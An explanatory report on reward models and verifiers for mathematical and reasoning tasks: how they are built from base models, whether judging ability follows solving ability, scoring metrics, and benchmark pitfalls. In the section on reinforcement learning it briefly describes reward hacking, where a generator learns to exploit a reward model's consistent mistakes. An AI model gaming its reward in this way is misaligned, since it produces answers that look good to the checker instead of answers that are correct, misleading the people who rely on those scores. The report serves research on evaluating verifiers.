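# How the quality of a reward model depends on the model it is built from, in reasoning tasks

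## Reward models, verifiers and the models they are built from

A reward model takes a problem and a proposed answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers nearly always build it from an existing large language model, called the base model, which they train further or prompt to act as a judge. In mathematics, code, science and logic, where an answer is right or wrong, a reward model that judges correctness is usually called a verifier. The scores help to choose among several answers, or to train the generator, the model that writes them. Either way, the resulting system "is only as reliable as the reward model itself", as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues wrote in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

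A base model can also attempt the problems itself, and it may be much worse at them than the generator. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three of the strongest models of 2025 wrote step-by-step solutions to olympiad problems. Hired mathematicians marked every step, and other models then marked the same steps. On question A6 from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim in its proof but proved it only for a single input. The human markers caught the error. An equality that holds at one point is not a polynomial identity, so the coefficients need not match. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance with 36 billion parameters, marked the step correct without mentioning this gap.

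Pandit and colleagues do not report whether Seed-OSS-36B could solve A6 unaided, but it probably could not, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got the problem wrong. Seed-OSS-36B's error on A6 was typical, as the averages they report imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps in the benchmark and rejected only about 37% of the wrong ones.

The judge may have missed the gap because it could not have written the proof. If judges generally miss errors in solutions they could not produce, a weaker model cannot safely check a stronger one on hard problems, and choosing a reward model means finding a strong solver. If not, a small judge may be enough, given the right training or prompt.

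### How a language model becomes a judge

The scalar reward model comes from the training of chat assistants, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, took a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version now standard, in which a small linear layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the response into the score.

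Training usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write as

L = −E [ log σ( R(p, τ⁺) − R(p, τ⁻) ) ]

Here p is the problem, τ⁺ the preferred answer, τ⁻ the rejected one and R the score. The logistic function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability, between 0 and 1, that the preferred answer wins. The lower that probability, the higher the loss, which E averages over all the pairs. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores are tied and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower.

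The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same problem. Adding ten points to every answer leaves it unchanged, so a high score does not by itself mean that an answer is correct, and the model will rank two wrong answers just as it ranks any other pair. The InstructGPT researchers had to set a zero point after training by shifting the scores until human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

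A solution to a mathematics problem can be labelled right or wrong without comparing it to another solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 grade-school problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They labelled each solution by its final answer, then trained a separate model, called an outcome verifier, to predict the label. The verifier's cross-entropy loss is −log r for a right solution and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the predicted probability of correctness. Its score can therefore be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. The labels are easy to produce but occasionally wrong, since a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as right. Even so, selecting solutions with the verifier improved results about as much as making the generator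 thirty times larger would have.

A process reward model scores each step. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the score of the whole solution is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, while a single step at 10% limits the score to at most 10%. On problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, choosing the solution with the highest score gave the correct answer 78.2% of the time. Their outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the answers. The two models were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment with identical data.

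Process reward models differ in what their step scores mean. Liu and colleagues distinguish correctness labels, which record whether a step is valid, from value labels, which record how likely a solution that starts this way is to end in the right answer. Developers can estimate value without human labour by having a model finish the solution many times from that step and counting how often it succeeds. These labels depend on that model's solving ability, because a step gets a low value if the model that finishes the solution is weak.

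The remaining kind keeps the language model's ability to write. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, fine-tuned models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a stronger version, the model first writes out a check of the solution, and the score is the average over 32 such checks. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it calculates $8 for the pair. A verifier that returns only a number gave this solution a 0.999 chance of being correct. The generative verifier worked out the bundle price, found the discrepancy and scored the solution 0.0015.

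Many generative verifiers are ordinary chat or reasoning models that are prompted to judge and given no further training, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Generative verifiers are also used well beyond school mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists verifiers for images and for agents that act over many turns.

### Selecting answers and training generators

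The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers to a problem, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. This needs only a correct ranking within one problem, so a Bradley–Terry score is enough. Zhang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter generative verifier to raise the share of grade-school problems that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got right from 73% to 93.4%. Rejection sampling needs a verdict on each answer, not just a ranking, because the judge discards the answers it rates as wrong and developers use the rest, often as new training data.

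In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score is used as the reward. The generator, here also called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's mistakes do more harm here than in best-of-N selection, where wrongly preferring an answer spoils that one result but doesn't change the generator. If the reward model makes the same mistake throughout a training run, the generator learns to produce whatever triggers it, which is called reward hacking.

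The judge must also run on every answer the generator samples. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VerifyBench* that running a judge that writes text takes about as much compute as the generation itself. The compute saved is a reason to prefer a judge smaller than the generator, whatever the effect on accuracy.

### With and without a reference answer

Much reinforcement learning on reasoning gives the judge the solution, so the judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), each training problem comes with a reference answer, and a program rewards the generator when its answer matches. The paper also trains the model to judge a candidate solution from the problem alone, without the reference, and rewards it for a correct verdict.

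Yan and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps a model judge responses. They collected 1,000 questions from general, logical and mathematical reasoning, each with one right and one wrong response, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged 94.00% of the responses correctly with the reference answer and 75.75% without it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.05% with it and 64.10% without it. Qwen3-4B with the reference answer scored 92.00%, well above the 80.15% that Qwen3-235B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters, scored without it.

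Judges can make mistakes even when they only have to match an answer to a reference. They marked correct answers wrong because several values came in a different order, or because an algebraic expression was left unsimplified. Meta's smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored only 44.15% with the reference. Still, these are failures to recognize that two expressions are the same. A judge without a reference has to work out for itself what the reference would have told it, so its ability to solve the problem could matter most there.

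Better data collection cannot remove the need for judges that work without a reference answer. A person who already had the answer would not need best-of-N to find it, and a proof has no short final answer to match. Researchers usually use references to build the judge and withhold them afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues needed the known answers only to label training solutions. Zhang and colleagues showed a reference solution to the model that wrote their sample checks, then left it out when they trained the verifier on those checks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses the known answer to each problem to grade the judge's verdicts, but never shows it to the judge.

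### Two meanings of "base model"

In most writing on language models, a base model is one that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token in a vast body of text. In writing on reward models, the phrase often means whatever model the reward model was built from, which may already have learned to follow instructions or reason at length. This report uses the wider sense and specifies the starting model's training where it matters.

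| Work | Starting model | State | How it became a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | GPT-3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | pretrained only | trained on right/wrong labels |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | GPT-3 | fine-tuned on demonstrations | trained on pairs |
| Lightman and colleagues | GPT-4 and smaller relatives | pretrained only, with extra mathematical text | trained on outcome or step labels |
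| Zhou and colleagues | 14 open models and GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | prompted |
| Yan and colleagues | mainly open chat and reasoning models | instruction-tuned or trained to reason | mostly prompted |
| Pandit and colleagues | open and closed models up to GPT-5 | instruction-tuned or trained to reason | mostly prompted |

The difference affects what a result can show. Zhou and colleagues can ask the same model to solve a problem and to judge answers to it, then compare how well it does each. A scalar reward model no longer writes solutions after its training, so researchers have to use the solving ability of the model it was built from. The training stages between pretraining and reward modeling also matter, and *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) examines how they change the resulting reward model.

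### Checking is easier than solving, or one cannot grade what one does not understand

Cobbe and colleagues assumed that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general", and this view has good support. Finding the two prime factors of a number can be very hard, but checking them takes only a multiplication. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the distinction between P and NP in computer science, and to psychology, where recognising a name on a list differs from recalling it. Language models can also rate a stronger model's output above their own without being able to match it.

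*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a graph to argue that checking reasoning is easier than producing it. The graph's points are intermediate results, and its arrows are valid deductions. A solver has to find a path from the problem to the answer, while a checker only has to test the arrows in a given path. If every point offered ten plausible moves and the solution took eight, a blind search would face a hundred million paths, but the checker would test only eight arrows.

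The argument assumes that the checker can tell a valid inference from an invalid one, which Seed-OSS-36B failed to do on A6. It also assumes that no steps are missing. On another olympiad problem, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, argued by cases and left one out. Checking the written steps one at a time will not reveal a missing case, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted that proof step too. A final answer on its own has no steps to check, and often the only way to test it is to solve the problem.

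People often use the strongest available model as verifier because they have the opposite intuition, that a judge needs to understand the problem. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a judge failing because it got the problem wrong. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. How likely are the bags to end up with the same contents? A 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as judge, worked out its own answer, 1/5, and marked the correct answer wrong.

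Being able to solve a problem did not guarantee a correct verdict either. In another of their problems, two numbers are each drawn from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Qwen2.5-72B found the right value, 13/18, while rejecting a weak model's muddled solution. But the same judge accepted a tidy solution from GPT-4o that left out the case where both numbers are 2 and gave 25/36.

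The two intuitions do not strictly contradict each other, because one compares two tasks for a single model and the other compares different models on a single task. A model may well check better than it solves and still be too weak a solver to check a particular proof. Pandit and colleagues found some support for both intuitions. When each of their three generators marked its own solutions, the share of steps it judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. That is easy to achieve, since approving every step would already make the two shares equal. Across models, the judges that missed the most errors were roughly those worst at hard mathematics, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some minimum solving ability to judge.

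## How to measure whether judging ability follows solving ability

Properly testing the link that Pandit and colleagues noticed requires measuring both how often each model solves a set of problems and how well it judges answers to the same problems. The procedure used by Zhou and colleagues is a good template. They made both measurements for fifteen models on 4,444 problems, a little over half of them mathematical.

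### From pass rates to a correlation

To measure solving ability first, Zhou and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 64 times and used the share of correct attempts as its pass rate. This takes far more compute than a single attempt, but it reduces noise. If a model solves a problem half the time, the result of a single attempt is random, and this noise makes any link between solving and judging look weaker than it is. With 64 attempts, the standard error on such a problem is about 6 percentage points. The average pass rate of all fifteen models also shows how hard each problem is.

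The next step is to collect answers to judge. From each model's 64 attempts at a problem, Zhou and colleagues drew eight, with four right and four wrong when possible. On very hard problems, they kept the few right answers and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. They included answers from all fifteen models because some models' mistakes are easier to spot than others'.

Every model then judges every answer, seeing the problem and the solution but not the answer key. Each of the fifteen judges gives about 533,000 verdicts, for a total of about eight million. Some outputs contain no usable verdict, often because the model ran out of space. Zhou and colleagues counted these as half "correct" and half "incorrect". *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a similar study of 37 models on nine datasets, discarded outputs that lacked a final answer in the required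 format, which makes a model that often fails to finish look better than it is.

The last step is to relate judging to solving, which researchers can do at three levels. One is across models, where they plot each model's score as a judge against its pass rate as a solver and compute the correlation. This is easy to do, but the evidence is weak, since a newer model may do both better just because it follows instructions better. Comparing models within one family, such as Qwen3 models of different sizes, removes some of the other differences like this one.

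Comparing problem by problem goes further. A single model's verdicts on problems it usually solves can be set against its verdicts on problems it usually fails. The trouble is that the problems it fails tend to be hard for every model, and answers to them may be hard to judge for other reasons. A fit across all models and problems can separate the two effects:

accuracy(m, x) = a_m + b_x + β · p_m(x)

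Here accuracy(m, x) is the share of correct verdicts that model m gives on answers to problem x, and p_m(x) is its pass rate on that problem. The term a_m captures how good a judge the model is in general, and b_x captures how easy the problem's answers are to judge. After accounting for both, β is the extra accuracy that comes with being able to solve this particular problem. If β is near zero while the correlation across models is high, better models are better judges, but not because they can solve the specific problem they are judging.

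### Scoring the verdicts

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, so it takes two rates to describe it:

TPR = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

TNR = wrong answers rejected / all wrong answers

These are the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The false positive rate, FPR, is 1 − TNR, and balanced accuracy is (TPR + TNR) / 2. Plain accuracy also depends on s, the share of the generator's answers that are right:

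accuracy = s · TPR + (1 − s) · TNR

If a generator is right 80% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything has an accuracy of 80%. But its TPR is 100% and its TNR is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than random guessing. Pandit and colleagues also use a stricter measure, balanced F1, which equals 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR) and is zero for a verifier that accepts everything. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to find the first error in a solution, its balanced accuracy was 49.4% and its balanced F1 was 2.5%.

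Someone who wants better answers from a generator cares most about the answers that the verifier lets through. The share of these that are right is the verifier's precision, and Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the generator's own accuracy. If A = s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, then

precision = s · TPR / A

gain = precision − s = s (1 − s) (TPR − FPR) / A

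If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the verifier accepts some answers, every factor except TPR − FPR is positive. The gain is therefore positive exactly when TPR exceeds FPR, meaning the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. This is equivalent to a balanced accuracy above 50%, because TPR − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The verifier that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 100%, so its gain is zero.

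The table compares it with three other imaginary verifiers, all judging the generator that is right 80% of the time.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 82% | 70% | 87.8% | 7.8 |
| Moderate | 90% | 70% | 86% | 80% | 92.3% | 12.3 |
| Strict | 70% | 90% | 74% | 80% | 96.6% | 16.6 |

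The strict verifier has the lowest plain accuracy but the highest gain. It has a higher gain than the moderate verifier, despite equal balanced accuracy, because it accepts fewer wrong answers. However, the generator has to write about 1.7 answers for each one the strict verifier accepts, compared with 1.3 for the moderate one.

All these rates require answers already known to be right or wrong. Where no answer key exists, people have to supply the labels, and small samples give vague rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, turn the label counts into a range of plausible values. If a judge rejects r wrong answers and accepts a, the plausible values of its TNR follow a Beta(1 + r, 1 + a) distribution. A judge that rejects 20 of 25 wrong answers has an estimated TNR of 80%, but the 95% range runs from about 61% to 91%. With 200 out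 of 250 it narrows to roughly 75% to 85%. (Shen and colleagues count a failed answer as the "positive", so what they call TPR is TNR in the definitions above.)

### Does verifier gain predict real improvement?

Verifier gain uses one round of verdicts to predict what would happen if the generator kept sampling until the verifier accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this prediction on twelve models, the three smallest from each of four families, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They paired each model as generator with every model as verifier, including itself, for a total of 144 pairs. For each problem, the generator wrote up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. If the verifier accepted none, they used the tenth answer.

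Across the pairs, the measured improvement rose with the predicted gain. The correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, which is consistent with gain's assumption of unlimited attempts. This is good evidence that gain can rank pairs of small models without resampling. It is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement, because the correlation could be high even if every prediction were too large. It also does not show that a verifier with a high gain will be good for training a generator, where static accuracy can be misleading.

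Forecasts can be too large when problems vary a lot in difficulty. If a generator always solves one problem and never solves another, a perfect verifier accepts every answer to the first and none to the second. Its precision is 100% and its gain is 50 points, but resampling doesn't help because the generator never produces a right answer to the second problem. Lu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the generator has some chance of solving each problem. But if that chance is 1%, ten attempts will include a right answer less than 10% of the time.

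Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the share of accepted answers that are right for each problem, then averaging over problems. If the verifier rejects all 64 answers to a problem, they use the share of right answers among all 64. In the two-problem example, their version of gain is zero, as it should be.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more general definition, which also covers verifiers that return scores rather than verdicts. Their generation-verification gap is

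gap(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) − J(f)

where J(f) is the average accuracy of generator f, and f[w_g] is the same generator after its answers have been reweighted by the scores of verifier g. Giving accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected ones 0 brings back verifier gain, worked out problem by problem.

An absolute gap is hard to compare across generators. If a generator is already 99% accurate, no verifier can add more than one point, and the mistakes that remain are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the improvement on each problem by the room left for it, and average over problems:

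relative gap = average over x of [ J(f[w_g], x) − J(f, x) ] / [ 1 − J(f, x) ]

The relative gap measures the change in accuracy on a problem as a share of the generator's remaining error, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts the same as a rise from 98% to 99%. It is undefined on problems that the generator always solves, and it magnifies any loss on problems that the generator nearly always solves. When Qwen-2 1.5B judged its own solutions to small Sudoku puzzles, the absolute gap was slightly positive, at 0.04 points, while the relative gap was −0.61%. Because the two can differ in sign, papers should report both.

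### Faults that create or hide a link

**One generator.** A test whose answers all come from a single model measures how well judges catch that model's mistakes. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of one right and one wrong answer, all written by GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly and GPT-4o 56.6%. On a second version, with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.8% and GPT-4o 53.9%. A ranking that reverses when the generator changes is a sign of this problem. The remedy is to use several generators and report a model's verdicts on its own answers separately.

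Models from the same family are not independent points in a correlation, because they share much of their training data and methods. Lu and colleagues plot 21 instruction-tuned or reasoning models, but these come from only four families. The families also overlap, since the four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. If one family is good at both solving and judging, it can change the slope of the line fitted to all the models. Refitting the line without each family in turn shows whether this has happened. Lu and colleagues also plot each family separately, which is more informative than the pooled line.

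**Size as a stand-in for ability.** Parameter counts are easy to look up, but they may be a poor measure of ability across generations of models. On step-by-step marking in *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 56.0% for Qwen2.5-72B and 54.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Using size instead of pass rates could therefore make judging seem not to depend on ability even if it does. Song and colleagues used pretraining compute, which accounts for the amount of training data but not for its quality or for later training.

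Even a score for the right model can be the wrong one to use if the model was run under different conditions. When Pandit and colleagues let gpt-oss-20B reason for longer, its balanced F1 rose from 59.7% to 70.9%, so pass rates and verdicts have to come from the same reasoning setting. For models that work as agents, the harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) also matters. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.2 wrote programs to judge 51 pairs of coding answers from JudgeBench. These programs got 61% of the pairs right with one harness and 98% with several others.

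**Contaminated test sets.** A model that saw a problem in training may remember the answer. This raises its pass rate and lets it judge solutions by comparing them with that answer, so contamination alone can make solving and judging correlate. One warning sign is a dataset whose results differ from the pattern in the others. In Lu and colleagues' results this was AIME, a set of American competition problems going back to 1983, and they suspect that some models had trained on similar problems. Another sign is a large drop in scores on new problems, though the new problems may simply be harder. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3% at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older test, and 37.3% on Hard2Verify, whose problems are newer and harder. To separate the two causes, researchers need old and new problems that are equally hard for models released before either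 set.

Average accuracy over problems of mixed difficulty can hide where a stronger solver is a better judge. Suppose two judges, one a stronger solver than the other, are tested on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. Both are 95% accurate on the easy problems and 55% on the hard ones, but on the medium ones the weaker solver is 60% accurate and the stronger one 90%. Their averages are 70% and 80%, a ten-point gap that would mislead someone choosing a judge for hard problems, where the two are equally accurate. Zhou and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between solving and judging over all problems, but quite different relationships when they split the problems by difficulty. Shen and colleagues object for the same reason to describing a judge by a single pair of error rates, and estimate separate rates for groups of answers that the judge is more or less confident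 about.

### What guessing earns when order counts

Many tests show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so Tan and colleagues show every pair in both orders. A judge that prefers the right answer in one order and the wrong answer in the other gets no credit.

This changes the score a judge can get by guessing. A judge that picks one of the two answers at random each time must be right twice, so it scores ½ × ½ = 25%. A judge with a fixed but arbitrary preference, say for the longer answer, chooses the same answer in both orders and scores 50% if length is unrelated to correctness. A judge that always chooses the answer shown first scores zero. Tan and colleagues also count one right verdict and one tie as correct, so a judge that picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie" scores one third.

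Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing and describe GPT-4o, which scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, as no better than that. This understates its performance, because a judge that guessed afresh each time would have scored about half as much. GPT-4o may have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may only have had stable preferences, and the combined score does not show which.

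The scoring rule also distorts comparisons with scalar reward models. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its choice, and random guessing always scores 50%. A Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, while Llama-3.1-8B prompted as a judge scored 40.9%. Some of that 21-point difference may come from the scoring rule rather than the training. Averaging the judge's accuracy over the two orders would be fairer, because random guessing would then score 50% for both kinds of model. A judge that is right in both orders on 41% of pairs, and in only one order on another 30%, would average 56%.

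### What the main test sets measure

Four public test sets come up often in work on reasoning verifiers, and they differ in what they require of a judge. They are JudgeBench, Hard2Verify, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) and *VerifyBench: A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Reasoning Verifiers Across Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). Yan and colleagues published a different test, also called VerifyBench, in the same year.

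| Test set | Work | What the judge sees | Who wrote the answers | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | one right and one wrong answer, in both orders | GPT-4o | 25% to 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | one good and three bad answers | mainly 20 different models | 25% |
| VerifyBench | Li and colleagues | one answer and the reference answer | QwQ-32B | 55%, by rejecting everything |
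| Hard2Verify | Pandit and colleagues | a solution divided into steps | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% balanced accuracy |

JudgeBench has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept only the questions that it sometimes but not always got right. This makes the pairs hard, but it also pushes GPT-4o's own solving score towards the middle. The remaining questions vary little in difficulty for GPT-4o, so any effect of difficulty is hard to see.

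Only 183 of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are mathematical. The rest test things such as safety, factual accuracy and following exact instructions, so the overall score can rank models differently from the mathematics score. In 2025 a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters led overall with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5%, but on mathematics Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% and the Skywork model 77.6%. Malik and colleagues took most of the prompts from unpublished conversations with chatbots and checked them against twenty common tests, so contamination was unlikely at first.

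Li and colleagues' VerifyBench is the least suited to this question because the judge always receives the reference answer, so the benchmark mainly tests answer matching. It has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with verdicts by human experts.

Hard2Verify comes closest to the most important case, where a judge without an answer key checks work at the edge of what models can do. It contains 1,860 marked steps from 200 solutions, and the marking took over 500 hours, or about 15 minutes per step. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, where remembering a final answer doesn't help. A step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake still counts as wrong, so judges that check each step only against the one before it will lose points, whatever their ability.

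Most of these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and a test stops being useful once the best models all score about the same. JudgeBench's coding pairs have reached that point. OpenAI's o3-mini got all 42 right in early 2025, and the best programs in *Veritas* missed one pair in 51. Models make more mistakes on the full set. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested four specialised decision models, meant to replace generative judges, and averaged their accuracy over both orders of each pair. They scored 81.1% to 84.6% on the pairs written by GPT-4o and 73.7% to 78.3% on those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But there are only 270 Claude pairs, so each score on them has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the test can barely rank the four models.

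RewardBench 2 still separates some current judges. In the same paper, Anthropic's Opus with reasoning scored 88.5% on a sample of 300 questions, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 82.7%. On the full set, excluding one category whose questions have several right answers, the four decision models scored between 78.1% and 87.5%. Those totals combine all the remaining subjects, so they don't show that the mathematics questions alone can separate judges.

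Hard2Verify is still difficult for some small models. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), Qwen3-8B reached an F1 score of only 33.4% on it, even with a method meant to improve its verification. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also uses the benchmark, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Neither result shows whether Hard2Verify can still rank the strongest models of late 2026. In 2025, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps but only 70.6% at finding the first error, so that task is the most likely to have room for improvement.

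Even that room will shrink. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 tests of language models and found that top scores bunch together as a test ages, with no meaningful difference between open-ended and closed questions. If the questions have an answer key, it is better to rebuild the test. Tan and colleagues' pipeline works with any such questions, and running it on new ones with several current generators would give pairs that are hard for today's judges. This would not work for proofs, because someone still has to mark the steps.

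## What the measurements show for models prompted to judge

Models that solve more problems are usually better judges of other models' answers. The size of this advantage depends on how hard the problems are, and it can disappear when a model checks its own work. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, which researchers prompted to judge without training them for it.

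### Solving and judging the same questions

JudgeBench gives the simplest comparison. Tan and colleagues had four models from 2024 answer the questions behind its 350 pairs, and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
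|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

(Tan and colleagues print Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round, but the percentages match whole numbers of questions only in the order given here.)

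Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score on both tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest on both. The overall scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.99, but four models are too few for that figure to be reliable.

Each model's overall scores for judging and solving are close, but guessing raises the judging score more. A judge must be right in both orders but can still get 25% to 50% by guessing, while a solver's guess at a coding problem is almost always wrong. The scores can therefore be used to rank the models at each task, but not to determine whether judging is easier than solving.

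Tan and colleagues found that models were better at judging than at solving in mathematics, but worse in coding. The coding result is firmer. Each of the four models solved 6 to 16 more of the 42 coding problems than it judged correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 27 and judged only 11 pairs correctly, about as many as it would have got by tossing a coin for each verdict. In mathematics, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better at judging than at solving, but out of 56 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged only three more correctly than it solved, and Llama only one more.

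The prompt may have strengthened the link between solving a question and judging responses to it. It instructed the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, so a model that could solve the question had a right answer to compare them with. With this prompt, GPT-4o judged five more pairs correctly in mathematics and one fewer in coding than with a prompt that asked only for a preference. This would fit if writing its own answer helped, since a number is easier to compare than a program. But the simpler prompt also gave GPT-4o no room to reason, which could explain the difference just as well.

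Extra reasoning improves judging even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 70.6% of the pairs correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. Of the 36 pairs it gained, 20 came from reasoning questions and only 7 from knowledge questions, although knowledge questions make up 44% of the set. Longer reasoning seems to help a model judge answers mostly on questions where it would also help a model find the answer.

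### How difficulty changes the link

Zhou and colleagues used fifteen models, enough to trace the shape of the relation between solving and judging, which four models can't show. They drew their problems from twelve benchmarks. Eight are mathematical and range from grade-school word problems to AIME, and the other four cover college-level knowledge, logic and graduate-level science. Apart from GPT-4o, the judges were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models ran with their long reasoning switched off, so the main results describe chat models and may not hold for reasoning models.

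Over all problems, a judge's balanced accuracy rises almost linearly with its pass rate. The trend is less regular for the logic and science questions, which Zhou and colleagues group as natural-language reasoning. At each level of difficulty, however, they found a different pattern.

| Problems | Average pass rate of the 15 models | What happens to balanced accuracy as the judge's pass rate rises |
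|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% to 30% | in mathematics it rises at first, then levels off at about 65%; elsewhere it stays flat |
| Medium | 40% to 50% | it rises in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80% to 90% | it rises in a straight line until the judge's pass rate is about 90%, then much faster |

Zhou and colleagues tested whether each relation was linear by fitting both a line and a flexible curve, then comparing how much of the variation between judges each explained. On medium problems, the two explained it equally well. On hard and easy problems, the curve usually explained 10 to 20 percentage points more, but on hard natural-language reasoning neither explained any of the variation.

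A stronger solver is a clearly better judge on medium problems, but may not be worth its cost on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for the same answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on both the easiest and the hardest problems, where neither judge improved accuracy by more than about 10 points. Most answers to the easiest problems were already right, and on the hardest problems neither judge could reliably tell which answers were right. The advantage also shrank when the answers came from stronger generators, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The main trends held when difficulty was estimated without an answer key, which someone using a judge normally doesn't have.

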